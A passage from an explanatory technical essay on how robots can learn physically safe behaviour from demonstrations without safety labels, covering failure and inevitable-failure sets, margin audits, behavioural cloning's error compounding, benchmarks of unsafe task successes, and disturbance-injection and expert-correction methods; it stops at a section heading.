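# Learning safe robot behaviour from demonstrations without safety labels

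## What demonstrations do and do not say about safety

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing out the steps. A person steers the robot by remote control, or an existing expert controller runs it, while a computer records the sensor readings and motor commands. Each recording is a demonstration. A learning algorithm uses a set of demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions.

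People who demonstrate a task try to do it well, so their recordings show a robot that avoids the wall and keeps hold of the plate. They contain almost nothing about how close the robot came to failing. A robot that learns from these recordings has to avoid failures it has never been shown.

### Two kinds of bad state

A robot's state is the list of quantities that affect what happens next, such as its position, its speed and the positions of nearby objects. Robotics has traditionally treated physical safety as avoiding an unsafe subset of these states (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*). Two different subsets could count as unsafe, and confusing them causes problems later.

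The failure set holds the states in which harm has already happened. The inevitable-failure set is larger, because it also holds the states from which a given robot can no longer avoid the failure set. Control theorists call it the backward reachable tube. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a car driven through a forest, where the trees make up the failure set. The inevitable-failure set adds every combination of position and speed from which no steering or braking can prevent a collision. Under their formal definition, a state is safe only if some way of controlling the robot keeps it out of the failure set permanently, even under the worst disturbance the model allows.

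Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at its full speed of 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed v. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where a is the braking deceleration, so it needs 0.5 m to stop from full speed and 0.125 m from half speed. The failure set contains the states in which the cart touches the wall. The inevitable-failure set also includes states in which it can no longer stop in time, such as any distance under 0.5 m at full speed. Worn brakes that manage only 0.8 m/s² increase the full-speed stopping distance to 0.625 m, which enlarges the inevitable-failure set but leaves the failure set unchanged.

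The demonstrators start braking fully at gaps between 0.7 and 0.9 m, 0.8 m on average, and stop with 0.2 to 0.4 m left. This remaining distance is the demonstrator's margin, the distance they keep in reserve before harm would occur. None of their successful runs enters the inevitable-failure set, because a run that did would end in the wall. Qadri and colleagues make the same point for safe demonstrations in general. A demonstrator who starts braking at 0.7 m has a gap of 0.2 + v²/2 left when the cart's speed has dropped to v, while the true boundary of the set is at v²/2. At every speed, the closest recorded state is therefore 0.2 m from the boundary.

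### Why labels are scarce

A safety label marks a state, an action, a moment or a whole trajectory as safe or unsafe. If builders had plenty of labels of both kinds, finding the boundary between safe and unsafe would be an ordinary classification problem, but they rarely have them.

Demonstration datasets contain few failures partly because failures are dangerous to collect. Sinha and colleagues observe that current data collection concentrates on successful expert runs, and that gathering a representative set of unsafe situations might require putting people and robots in harm's way. Failures are also hard to produce on demand because, as *FailureGen* (2026) points out, they can depend on a particular combination of robot motion, object position and contact. Its method transfers the motion from a recorded failure to a new scene and generates a video of the outcome, but the motion may fail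 differently there or even succeed, so the new video cannot simply reuse the old label. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that teams frequently discard the failures that do occur or label them only coarsely.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists two datasets that include failed runs. RoboMIND has about 5,000 real failures under remote control, with their causes annotated, and RBM-1M has more than a million trajectories, including failed and suboptimal ones. But a run counts as a failure when the robot doesn't complete the task, even if nothing unsafe happened. A gripper that closes on air, for example, has failed without harming anything.

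Some constraints are also hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, contrast a limit on joint torque, which an engineer can specify directly, with the rule that a kitchen robot should not break plates. The rule about plates is hard to formalise, and it is easy to forget because any human helper would take it for granted. Similarly, Qadri and colleagues' off-road vehicle has to avoid terrain that would flip it over, but nobody has a simple formula for such terrain.

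Whether an action is safe also depends on context. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) notes that spilling liquid is a serious hazard in the home of an older adult but may matter much less on a factory floor. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and they consider it infeasible to list all such rules. A safety label attached to a physical state can therefore be correct at one time and wrong at another. *AnySafe* (2025) partly addresses this by letting the user specify the constraint at run time with an image of objects in the forbidden region, but its robot arm still needed 300 labelled trajectories to learn which images count as similar.

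### Five grades of supervision

Methods differ in how much they ask for beyond the demonstrations. In rough order of labelling effort:

1. **Safe demonstrations only.** Somebody vouches for the set as a whole and adds nothing else. Ahmed and colleagues work this way: they build a region around the demonstrations from the recordings and the policy's own vision system.
2. **Demonstrations plus a known task reward.** A reward is a score for how well a run serves the task, for instance by being short. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume a known cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and a known model of how the robot moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop the second assumption and learn the motion model from the demonstrations themselves.
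3. **Plus unlabelled or simulated rollouts.** A rollout is one run of a policy, and here nobody marks how it went. Kim and colleagues repeatedly train new policies and compare them with the expert. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns what to discourage from unlabelled observations while the learner practises. The practice runs may crash, which is why a simulator is attractive.
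4. **Plus labels on whole trajectories.** Someone sorts out some runs as bad without saying where they went wrong. *OSIL* (2026) infers safety from such "non-preferred" runs, on the argument that they are often feasible to collect when exact safety costs are hard to specify. *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a limited number of them beside a large pile of unlabelled runs.
5. **Plus labels at every step.** A person or an instrument marks each moment. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, have a simulator do it: every object carries a health value that falls with excessive force, heat or contact with liquid.

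The grades are not strictly nested. For example, *SafeMIL* has trajectory labels but no reward, so it ranks above the work of Chou and colleagues in one respect and below it in another.

Chou and colleagues give a way to calculate how much a finer label narrows down the possible unsafe sets. They divide the state space into G cells, each either safe or unsafe, which makes 2^G possible unsafe sets. If a run passes through T different cells, starts and ends in safe ones, and is labelled "unsafe", the label rules out only the sets in which all T − 2 middle cells are safe, or one candidate in 2^(T−2). For a run through seven cells, that is one in 32. A label that identifies a single undecided cell as unsafe rules out half of all candidates.

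The finer label is also harder to give. Anyone can see the cart hit the wall, but few onlookers could say at what distance from the wall the crash became unavoidable. A robot needs that distance to brake in time.

### Why safe data leave the boundary open

At the lowest grade, the learner has only safe demonstrations. Let D be the set of states visited in them, and U any proposed set of forbidden states. The demonstrations contradict U only if U contains a state in D, so every U that doesn't overlap D fits the data perfectly. These sets range from the empty set, which forbids nothing, to the set of all states outside D, which forbids everything unvisited. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie.

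In the cart's recordings at 1 m/s, the gap to the wall never falls below 0.7 m. These recordings fit a safety boundary at 0.7 m, at the true value of 0.5 m, or at 0.1 m, and they also fit no boundary at all. A robot that uses the 0.1 m boundary will drive into the wall. A robot that forbids every state missing from the recordings won't crash from setting the boundary too close to the wall, but it also won't creep up and park 5 cm away, which the cart can do safely.

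Chou and colleagues counted the sets of cells that could be forbidden in a toy world of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2^25 candidate sets, about 33.6 million. The table shows how many remain after each safe demonstration. The first count uses only the safe paths. The second also uses the knowledge that the demonstrators wanted short paths, so any shorter path they passed up must cross a forbidden cell.

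| Demonstrations | Safe paths only | Plus shorter paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column consists of powers of two because safe paths show only that the cells they cross are safe, leaving every other cell undecided. After four demonstrations, eight cells remain undecided, which leaves 2^8, or 256, candidate sets of forbidden cells. Knowing the demonstrators' goal rules out far more candidates than another safe path would. Three candidates still remain, because at least one of two cells must be forbidden and no task in that world offers a shortcut through only one of them.

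More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Ten thousand more runs by the same cautious drivers would cover the region above 0.7 m thoroughly but would not show whether 0.6 m is safe. Different tasks help somewhat because they take the demonstrator to new places, and Kim and colleagues pool tasks for this reason. But each new safe run shows only that the states it visits are safe, never that a state is forbidden.

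A learning algorithm returns one boundary rather than the whole family, but something other than evidence about danger determines which one. Kim and colleagues describe how a technical setting unrelated to safety can produce an extreme answer. If the training method makes the learner spread its behaviour over all reachable states, as is common practice, the constraint that best separates learner from expert is the one that forbids every state the expert did not visit.

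### Where negative evidence comes from

Negative evidence is any information from which a learner can infer that something is unsafe when no demonstration shows it. The methods draw it from four main sources, and the cart example illustrates the assumptions behind each one.

A learner can infer a constraint from reward that the demonstrators gave up. Suppose the cart earns more reward the later it brakes. The demonstrators could have braked at 0.6 m and did not, so the learner infers that a constraint forbade it. This works if they were trying to maximise reward. If they were just being cautious, the learner mistakes their caution for a constraint and puts the boundary near 0.7 m. Chou and colleagues' method can allow for demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by a known factor, but if that factor is large, the learner may be able to infer little about the constraint.

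The learner measures distance from the data and treats whatever looks unfamiliar as dangerous. It needs no reward or crash to learn from, but it also flags full speed at 0.6 m, even though the cart could still stop with 0.1 m to spare.

*Simulated failures.* A simulated cart can hit a wall as often as the learner needs to find the boundary at 0.5 m, but the result depends on how accurately the brakes are simulated. If the real brakes reach only 0.8 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 0.6 m will hit the wall, even though it stopped in time in simulation. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes more generally that generated failures inherit the simulator's appearance, its dynamics and its list of what can go wrong. Zhang and colleagues combine simulated failures with forgone reward. Their learned motion model generates higher-reward behaviour near the demonstrations, and the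 learner treats this behaviour as evidence of what the constraint rules out, without any robot carrying it out.

A person can label a few runs or moments as bad, but this presupposes that there are bad ones to label. The labels also have to be used carefully. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to copy successful runs only. The cloned policy collided in 13.1 per cent of simulated trials overall and 30.7 per cent in the worst of three environments. They then tried reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards and penalties. This method collided in 12.3 per cent of trials when trained on successes alone and 14.8 per cent when collision runs were mixed in. The increase may be noise, given the spread between repeated runs, but adding the collision runs did not improve the result. A robot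 can learn what to avoid from a collision run, but the run contains no action worth copying. Collisions fell when Wang and colleagues used the collision runs only to help estimate how good each situation was, and took the actions to imitate from successful runs alone.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Ahmed and colleagues note that imitation learning has no universal definition of safety. In the literature, "safe" may mean that the robot does no harm, that it will succeed at the task, or that it stays close to its training data. Their own definition combines the last two. They call a policy safe within a region if it reaches its best attainable success rate there, and they limit the region to places where the goal is visible and the camera view resembles the demonstrations. This definition does not cover harm, although the construction includes a minimum height above the table.

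A robot can complete a task without doing it safely. In the tests reported in *SafeStage* (2026), 23.90 per cent of all rollouts completed the task while violating a safety requirement. These unsafe successes made up 70.84 per cent of the successful runs. Violation rates depend heavily on the tasks. *SafeManip* (2026) found violations in 29 to 42 per cent of rollouts on one benchmark, depending on the policy, and in 3 to 27 per cent on another. It also found that failed runs handled each hazardous situation worse than successful ones did, so success is some evidence of safety, but not enough. Safety without success also matters for scoring, because a policy that does nothing may appear perfectly safe (*MANIGUARD*, 2026).

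Staying close to the demonstrations does not guarantee success either. In Ahmed and colleagues' candy-sorting experiment, a controller kept a real robot arm inside the region that resembled the demonstrations, but the arm still failed in roughly one run in seven.

Unfamiliar situations are not always harmful. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) introduces a dataset that deliberately includes anomalies that are not failures, such as an unknown object in the scene. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also aims to separate failures from harmless novelty. It combines a test for unfamiliar observations with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions.

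The most awkward case is when the demonstrations themselves include harm. When Balaji and colleagues gave human operators live feedback on the damage they were causing in simulation, the operators' demonstrations became significantly safer on several tasks. This means that without the feedback, they had been doing avoidable damage while completing those tasks. A robot that stays close to such demonstrations will repeat the damage.

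## How a cloned policy inherits the demonstrator's margin, and how it loses it

A policy that copied its demonstrators perfectly would keep the same distance from the wall as they did. Every cloned policy makes some copying mistakes, and its only room for error is the demonstrators' margin. A builder can measure that margin before training.

### Measuring the margin in the recordings

In a margin audit, the builder records, for each demonstration, the smallest distance to anything the robot must not hit, the largest contact force, and the shortest time to contact (the distance to an obstacle divided by the approach speed).

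These numbers need to be sorted by speed. In every recording of the cart, the smallest gap comes at the end, when the cart is standing still 0.2 to 0.4 m from the wall, so it doesn't show how fast the cart was going as it got close. Time to contact is a better measure because it includes speed, but it ignores braking. A cart doing 0.5 m/s at 0.3 m from the wall and a cart doing 1 m/s at 0.6 m would both hit it in 0.6 s. But the slower cart needs 0.125 m to stop, which leaves 0.175 m, while the faster one needs 0.5 m, which leaves only 0.1 m. When the builder knows the braking deceleration, the most useful number is therefore the gap minus the stopping distance, because it measures how far the cart is from the inevitable-failure set. Most manipulation tasks have no such formula, so their audits have to use raw distances, forces and times, compared at similar speeds.

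The numbers also need sorting by operator. Suppose one driver always starts braking at 0.9 m and another always at 0.7 m, with equally many runs each. Judging by the mean of 0.8 m, a typical run has 0.3 m to spare, but half of the runs have only 0.2 m. A low percentile, such as the value that only 5 per cent of runs fall below, would show the smaller margin.

*DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates robot-arm demonstrations in simulation, includes a safety check that lists the contacts a task needs, such as the fingers touching a banana, and counts the force of every other monitored contact between robot and scene as illegal. It also measures how far the robot displaces the container. The training penalty caps large contact forces, but the safety measurement does not, so a heavy blow still scores worse than a bump.

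An audit can also miss differences between loads too small to cause damage. The damage score of Balaji and colleagues is zero until the load on an object passes a threshold, then grows in proportion to the excess, so an egg squeezed to just under its threshold scores the same as one barely touched. That is reasonable for counting damage, but a builder who wants to know the margin has to record the load itself.

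### What the training objective rewards

Behavioural cloning chooses the policy's parameters θ to minimise a loss, typically something like

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(o_i) − a_i‖²

Here o_i is a recorded observation, a_i is the action the demonstrator took, π_θ(o_i) is the action the policy would take, and N is the number of recorded pairs. The formula has no term for obstacles, so the policy inherits a margin only because the recorded actions contain one.

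Suppose a robot drives past a post, the demonstrators leave 0.3 m of clearance, and the policy's heading is 5° off. After one metre, the clearance grows to about 0.39 m if the error points away from the post and shrinks to about 0.21 m if it points towards it. The squared error is 25 in both cases, so training penalises the harmless error as much as the one that reduces clearance. The loss also gives every recorded moment equal weight. If only a few moments in each recording are close to a hazard, the policy can reach a low average loss while copying those moments badly.

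### Copying careless runs

The cloning loss has no term for how much safety margin a run left, so careless runs count as much as careful ones. A car trained on drivers who roll through stop signs has a lower loss if it rolls through them too. Discarding failed runs does not help, because the careless runs succeeded.

Balaji and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct test of this inheritance. In simulation, they trained one policy on the runs that operators recorded with a live damage display, one on the runs without it, one on all the runs, and two on data with damaging episodes or damaging moments removed. They ran each policy 30 times per task and counted a run as safe if it finished the task and every object kept more than 95 of its 100 health points. On the countertop-wiping task, the policy trained on all the runs finished every time, but only 35 per cent of its runs were safe.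 Across all five tasks, policies trained on all the runs, or on those without the display, often finished unsafely. Damage information substantially narrowed the gap between finishing and finishing safely.

They also moved two pairs of policies to a real arm, one pair for shelving a cereal box and one for pouring water near a laptop. The policies trained without damage information behaved unsafely in 75 per cent of 20 trials, compared with 15 per cent for those trained on the filtered episodes. The filtered policies completed about as many tasks (75 per cent against 70). The filtered training set also drew on runs recorded with the display, so the sets differed in more than their damage, but safer data still produced safer behaviour. A stricter test would measure clearance on the same scale in the demonstrations and in the policy's own runs, and calculate how much of it the policy keeps.

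*MobileH2R* (2025) gives a second comparison, for a wheeled robot that learns from synthetic demonstrations to take objects from a person's hand. Even when the demonstrations avoided future obstacles and constrained the robot's final pose, the trained robot touched the person in 10.9 per cent of runs. Removing only the avoidance of future obstacles raised the rate to 16.1 per cent, and removing only the pose constraints raised it to 19.8 per cent.

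### Averaging two safe manoeuvres

The same observation sometimes appears in the data with different actions, and the squared-error loss then pulls the policy towards their mean. If p is the predicted action and a the demonstrated one, the expected loss E[(p − a)²] has the derivative 2(p − E[a]) with respect to p, which is zero at p = E[a].

The mean is harmless when everything between two safe actions is also safe. A braking point halfway between 0.7 m and 0.9 m is as acceptable as either. But suppose a post with a radius of 0.2 m is in the robot's way. In half of the recordings the demonstrators aim 0.5 m to the left of its centre, and in the other half 0.5 m to the right. The mean of these targets is the centre of the post. If 60 per cent of the demonstrators go left, the mean is 0.1 m left of centre, still inside the post. Every recording has a comfortable margin, so the margin audit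 would not reveal the collision.

Generative policies avoid this by learning the distribution of demonstrated actions instead of the single best guess that a squared-error policy learns. Diffusion and flow-matching policies turn random noise into an action in steps, and training makes these actions follow the distribution in the data. At the post, a well-trained generative policy picks left or right and rarely anything in between. It could still fail by switching between left and right from one moment to the next. Partly for this reason, many such policies generate a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, at once.

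The same property makes the policy copy careless demonstrations. If one demonstration in ten passes very close to the post, a policy that reproduces the distribution will do so about one time in ten. For a generative policy, the low percentiles of the margin audit therefore roughly predict how often it will leave little margin.

### Delay and measurement error

The recordings already include the human driver's reaction time. A driver who brakes at 0.8 m made the decision slightly earlier, but the recording pairs the observation "0.8 m" with the braking command. A policy trained on this pair starts computing only when it observes 0.8 m.

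Suppose sensing and computation take 0.2 s and the position estimate overstates the gap to the wall by 0.1 m. When the cart observes a gap of 0.8 m, the true gap is 0.7 m. At 1 m/s it travels 0.2 m before the brakes engage, so it starts braking 0.5 m from the wall. Its stopping distance is also 0.5 m, so it stops at the wall with no margin.

This is the outcome for the average driver. A copy of the driver who brakes at 0.9 m stops 0.1 m short of the wall. A copy of the driver who brakes at 0.7 m starts braking at 0.4 m and hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s. The builder can check for this in advance by comparing the reserve found in the audit with v·d + e, where v is the speed, d the delay and e the position error. Here the sum is 0.3 m, more than the 0.2 m the later-braking driver keeps in reserve. At half speed the same delay adds only 0.1 m to the sum, which is another reason to sort the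 audit by speed.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, explain that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target that was right when the computation began can be out of date when the robot acts. A robot can carry out earlier actions while it computes the next ones, but its designers must then decide when a new observation should replace the sequence already under way. This decision matters more when the robot carries out actions in chunks. A chunk of eight actions at 20 actions per second lasts 0.4 s. If the robot finishes each chunk before it looks again, it cannot respond to changes during that time, and at 1 m/s it travels 0.4 m between observations.

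### Small errors that compound

A cloned policy trains on states the demonstrators visited, but it runs in states its own actions lead to. A small steering error takes it slightly off the recorded paths, where its predictions are less reliable, so the next error is likely to be larger.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded this effect. Suppose a run has T steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the policy departs from the expert with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake, so that mistake can add a loss of up to T. It can happen at any of the T steps, so the expected extra loss is at most εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, and doubling the length of the run quadruples it to 40. If the policy recovered at once from every mistake, the extra loss would be about εT, or 0.1 for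 the 100-step run.

A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in which the expert also labels states that the learned policy reaches. Their bound grows as uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. This factor is small in open space but can be very large close to the inevitable-failure set, where a single wrong action may carry the robot into states from which no expert can save it.

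These bounds shaped thinking about cloning for over a decade, but later results have been both more and less favourable to it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses a logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. The result assumes that the policy class can represent the expert and that the total payoff of a run stays within a fixed range.

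Robots usually have continuous actions, such as steering angles. For these, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much more pessimistic result. It considers smooth, deterministic experts and systems that are exponentially stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. Even then, the errors a smooth, deterministic imitator makes in execution can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This applies to any algorithm that learns such an imitator from expert data alone, whether by cloning or by offline reinforcement learning.

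An error that grows exponentially can use up a margin abruptly. If a position error of 1 mm grows by 5 per cent per step, it reaches about 13 cm after 100 steps and passes 30 cm, the cart's average reserve, 17 steps later. A short test run could therefore look fine without showing whether a longer one would stay within the margin.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify exceptions. An imitator can do better if its actions jump rather than vary smoothly, if they depend on more than the current state, or if their randomness varies strongly with the state. Action chunks depend on an earlier observation, and diffusion policies are random, which helps explain why both work well in practice. Experiments in the paper support this explanation. Chunking can limit compounding error, but it makes the robot slower to react.

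The pessimistic result also does not apply if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which a builder can arrange.

### Unsafe successes in current policies

A policy can lose part or all of its margin and still finish the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in vision-language-action models, large policies that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. It tested 18 policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The 27 entries cover 24 distinct policies.

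The benchmark leaves the original tasks unchanged and checks the recorded runs afterwards against eight families of constraints:

| What the constraint limits | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Peak force over all monitored contacts | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not the target | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
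| Downward slip of a grasped object | 2 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | None allowed |

Only constraints that make sense for a task count. For example, a robot has to tilt a wine bottle to slide it into a rack, so the tilt limit does not apply to that task.

For each constraint with a numerical limit, the benchmark calculates a signed margin at every step. For an upper limit, this is the threshold minus the measured value. The benchmark keeps the lowest margin of the run, and a run is safe if no applicable margin falls below zero. A separate severity index distinguishes slight from serious violations. It rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at a fixed higher value (400 N for the force limits). A contact of 201 N scores 0.005, while 500 N scores the maximum of 1. A policy's index is the average of the worst score in each run.

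On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies had an average success rate above 90 per cent, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit. More successful policies were not reliably safer. Among five kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested on the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe runs stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent. Nearly half of the additional successes were unsafe. The robot touched something in almost all of the safe runs, so inaction does not explain why they were safe.

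These rates depend on where the limits are set. With a force limit of 100 N, the average share of successes that are unsafe rises from 19.6 to 37.2 per cent on LIBERO and from 45.9 to 71.1 per cent in the kitchen. With a limit of 500 N, it falls to 10.5 and 25.5 per cent. Many violations are also brief. In the typical LIBERO run that breaks the peak-force limit, the force never stays above it for longer than one control step (0.05 s), and the height of such a peak depends partly on the simulator's contact model. Requiring the force to stay above the limit for two steps removes 64 per cent of the force violations on LIBERO and 30 per cent in the kitchen. Even then, 26 to 46 per cent of kitchen successes remain unsafe. The ranking of the policies changes less than the rates do, so the benchmark is more convincing for comparing policies than for estimating how dangerous each one is.

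Fan and colleagues looked at 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded. On 26 of them, every policy that succeeded sometimes did so unsafely. On four tasks, even the best policy broke a limit in more than half of its successful runs. In one of those four, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit.

Fan and colleagues' results show that unsafe success is common, but they do not prove that the policies learned it from their demonstrations, because only the policies' own runs were scored. The people who demonstrated the drawer task may have hit the furniture too. The task as posed may also be almost impossible to do without exceeding the limit, or the demonstrations may have been gentle and the policies lost the margin later. Fan and colleagues point to training objectives and success criteria that ignore force and displacement.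 Two of the tabletop policies had further training by reinforcement learning, and 76.4 and 78.2 per cent of their runs were safe, which is within the range of the purely imitative policies.

Scoring the demonstrations with the same limits would help to separate these explanations. In simulation this would take little computation, provided the recordings contain the necessary forces and positions. Fan and colleagues rescored 600 stored runs in 1.3 seconds on one processor core. Scoring is harder on a real robot. By their count, the benchmark needs nine signals: a standard arm provides three directly, five need calibrated sensors or models, and the movement of other objects requires external tracking, for example with cameras. Fan and colleagues tried a reduced version on a small real arm. In simulation, they also used the benchmark's results as training labels to make one policy safer.

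### Selecting demonstrations

The most obvious remedy is to drop the careless runs. Balaji and colleagues' episode filter removes every demonstration in which any object's health falls below 95. Their finer filter removes only the moments that lead to damage within the next eight steps. This keeps more data, but they note that it is short-sighted. Suppose the cart runs at 20 steps per second and a driver brakes at 0.4 m. The crash became unavoidable at 0.5 m, about 0.65 s or 13 steps before the impact. An eight-step filter would delete the crash and the last part of the braking but keep the moment when the driver should have braked and did not. Removing the whole episode avoids this but throws away good data. Both filters also need a measure of damage, so they require much more supervision than demonstrations alone.

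Some builders prefer to score demonstration quality automatically. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven such scores on a simple simulated task in which an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. He corrupted 40 per cent of the demonstrations in known ways, computed the scores without the corruption labels, and trained a policy on the demonstrations each score ranked highest. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so differences in the amount of data could not affect the comparison.

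When the defects were subtle, such as shaky movements or recordings cut short, an outlier detector called an isolation forest raised the policy's success rate from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent, close to the 72.0 per cent achieved by perfect selection, though the results varied a lot between repeats. Results were much worse when the defect was a wrong action at a decisive moment, in this case opening the gripper while carrying the object. The table gives the results for this defect. Detection is the probability that the score ranks a clean demonstration above a defective one, so 0.5 is chance.

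| Basis for selection | Detection | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels (perfect selection) | – | 62.7% |
| Distance to the most similar demonstrations | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the average trajectory | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| No selection | – | 36.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.24 | 27.3% |

The smoothness score ranked defective demonstrations above clean ones. Only the scores that took the arm's path into account detected the defect, and even the better of them recovered less than half of the lost success. Bedi's explanation is that random wobble averages out over many demonstrations, while a systematic wrong action does not. The study is clearly limited, since it used one toy task with three repeats, and Bedi chose the defects partly because they would separate the two kinds of score. Some of the differences in the table are within the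 noise.

These scores have a further problem for safety, because Bedi judged them by task success. A demonstration that passes 2 cm from a vase and completes the task has no defect by that standard, and it may well be smooth and typical. A score based only on the actions does not measure how close the robot came to the vase. Filtering out outliers can even remove the careful demonstrations, if most operators are careless. Direct measurements of clearance or force are therefore a better basis for selection where the builder can get them.

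Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, judges demonstrations by how they affect the trained policy. His method, CUPID, runs the policy and traces its successes and failures back to individual demonstrations using influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if a training example had more or less weight. Someone has to mark each test run as a success or a failure. To use CUPID for safety, the builder would also need a way to recognise unsafe successes and count them as failures.

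More careful demonstrations can also be harder to copy. *MobileH2R* tested demonstrations in which the robot kept its camera on the object. The policy trained on them performed worse, because in many of them the robot stalled or moved in jerks while lining itself up.

### Recording recoveries on purpose

Selecting among demonstrations cannot add behaviour that no demonstrator showed. A driver who always brakes by 0.7 m never shows what to do at full speed at 0.6 m, which is the situation the delayed cart reaches. Builders can create such situations by disturbing the robot while the demonstrator is controlling it. DART, an early method of this kind, adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands and adjusts the noise to resemble the errors the learned policy is likely to make. The demonstrator has to correct for the noise, and these corrections are recorded for the policy to learn from.

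Random noise rarely pushes the robot straight at a hazard. *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses the most dangerous disturbance at each moment. It uses a function l(x) that is positive when state x lies outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. From l and a model of how the robot moves, it computes a value V(x), the smallest l that the robot will reach from x if it acts as safely as possible under the worst-case bounded disturbance. States with V at or below zero make up the inevitable-failure set. During recording, the system adds the disturbance that lowers V fastest to the expert's command, at a strength drawn at random at every step. The data set stores the expert's command without the disturbance, so the policy learns how the expert corrects for it.

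On the cart, the disturbance would push it towards the wall. The driver would brake at 0.8 m as usual, but the cart would slow down less than expected, so the recording would contain many examples of hard braking at smaller gaps.

Ciftci and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot steering around obstacles, with an automatic controller as the expert. When the maximum disturbance was 20 per cent of the robot's steering range, the learned policy collided in 19 per cent of runs. At 40 per cent the rate fell to 11 per cent, and at 60 per cent to 7 per cent. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not make the policy safer in the same experiment, so the direction of the disturbance evidently matters more than its presence. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) presents a successor method that chooses the disturbance using model predictive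 control, which plans ahead with a model of the robot. The paper compares this method with the same three kinds of noise and also finds fewer collisions with larger disturbances.

This safety comes with some loss of performance. The cost of the collision-free runs, which combines measures such as distance to the goal and control effort, rose by about 6 per cent between the smallest and the largest disturbance, because the data contained more emergencies and less ordinary driving. Beyond a certain strength, the disturbance can also take the robot into situations that the expert cannot recover from, which is a nuisance in simulation but dangerous with a real robot and a human demonstrator.

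The method must also be given the failure set and at least an approximate model of the robot's motion. Its information about danger comes from these, not from the demonstrations. A map of the obstacles is enough to specify the failure set for navigation, but a rule such as not breaking plates is much harder to specify.

Induced errors also interfere with the margin audit. A recording in which the system pushed the cart to within 0.1 m of the point of no return looks like careless driving, so a filter on clearance would discard the recoveries that the builder deliberately collected. The recordings should therefore include the disturbance, so that whoever runs the audit can distinguish a driver who was pushed from one who chose to brake late.

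### Expert corrections

DAgger uses the errors a policy actually makes, rather than using disturbances to imitate errors it might make. The builder trains a policy, lets it drive, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This addresses the cause of compounding error. The expert must remain available through several rounds of training and be able to name the right action without being in control, which is easy for a software controller but awkward for a person. The method also requires running an unfinished policy, which may reach dangerous states before it has learned how to leave them.

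DAgger does not prioritize dangerous states. Ciftci and colleagues combined it with their own method, SAFE-GIL, by disturbing the robot during the expert's part of the runs. The resulting policy was significantly safer than one trained with DAgger alone and performed the task better than one trained with SAFE-GIL alone.

SafeDAgger, a later variant, reduces both the expert's workload and the risk. It trains a second model to predict when the policy is about to depart from the expert by more than a set amount, and the expert takes over at those moments. Ciftci and colleagues object to defining safety as closeness to the expert, because departing from the expert is not the same as approaching the failure set. In the post example, a 5° heading error would trigger the same intervention whether it turned the robot away from the post or toward it.

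## Inferring the constraint the demonstrator obeyed

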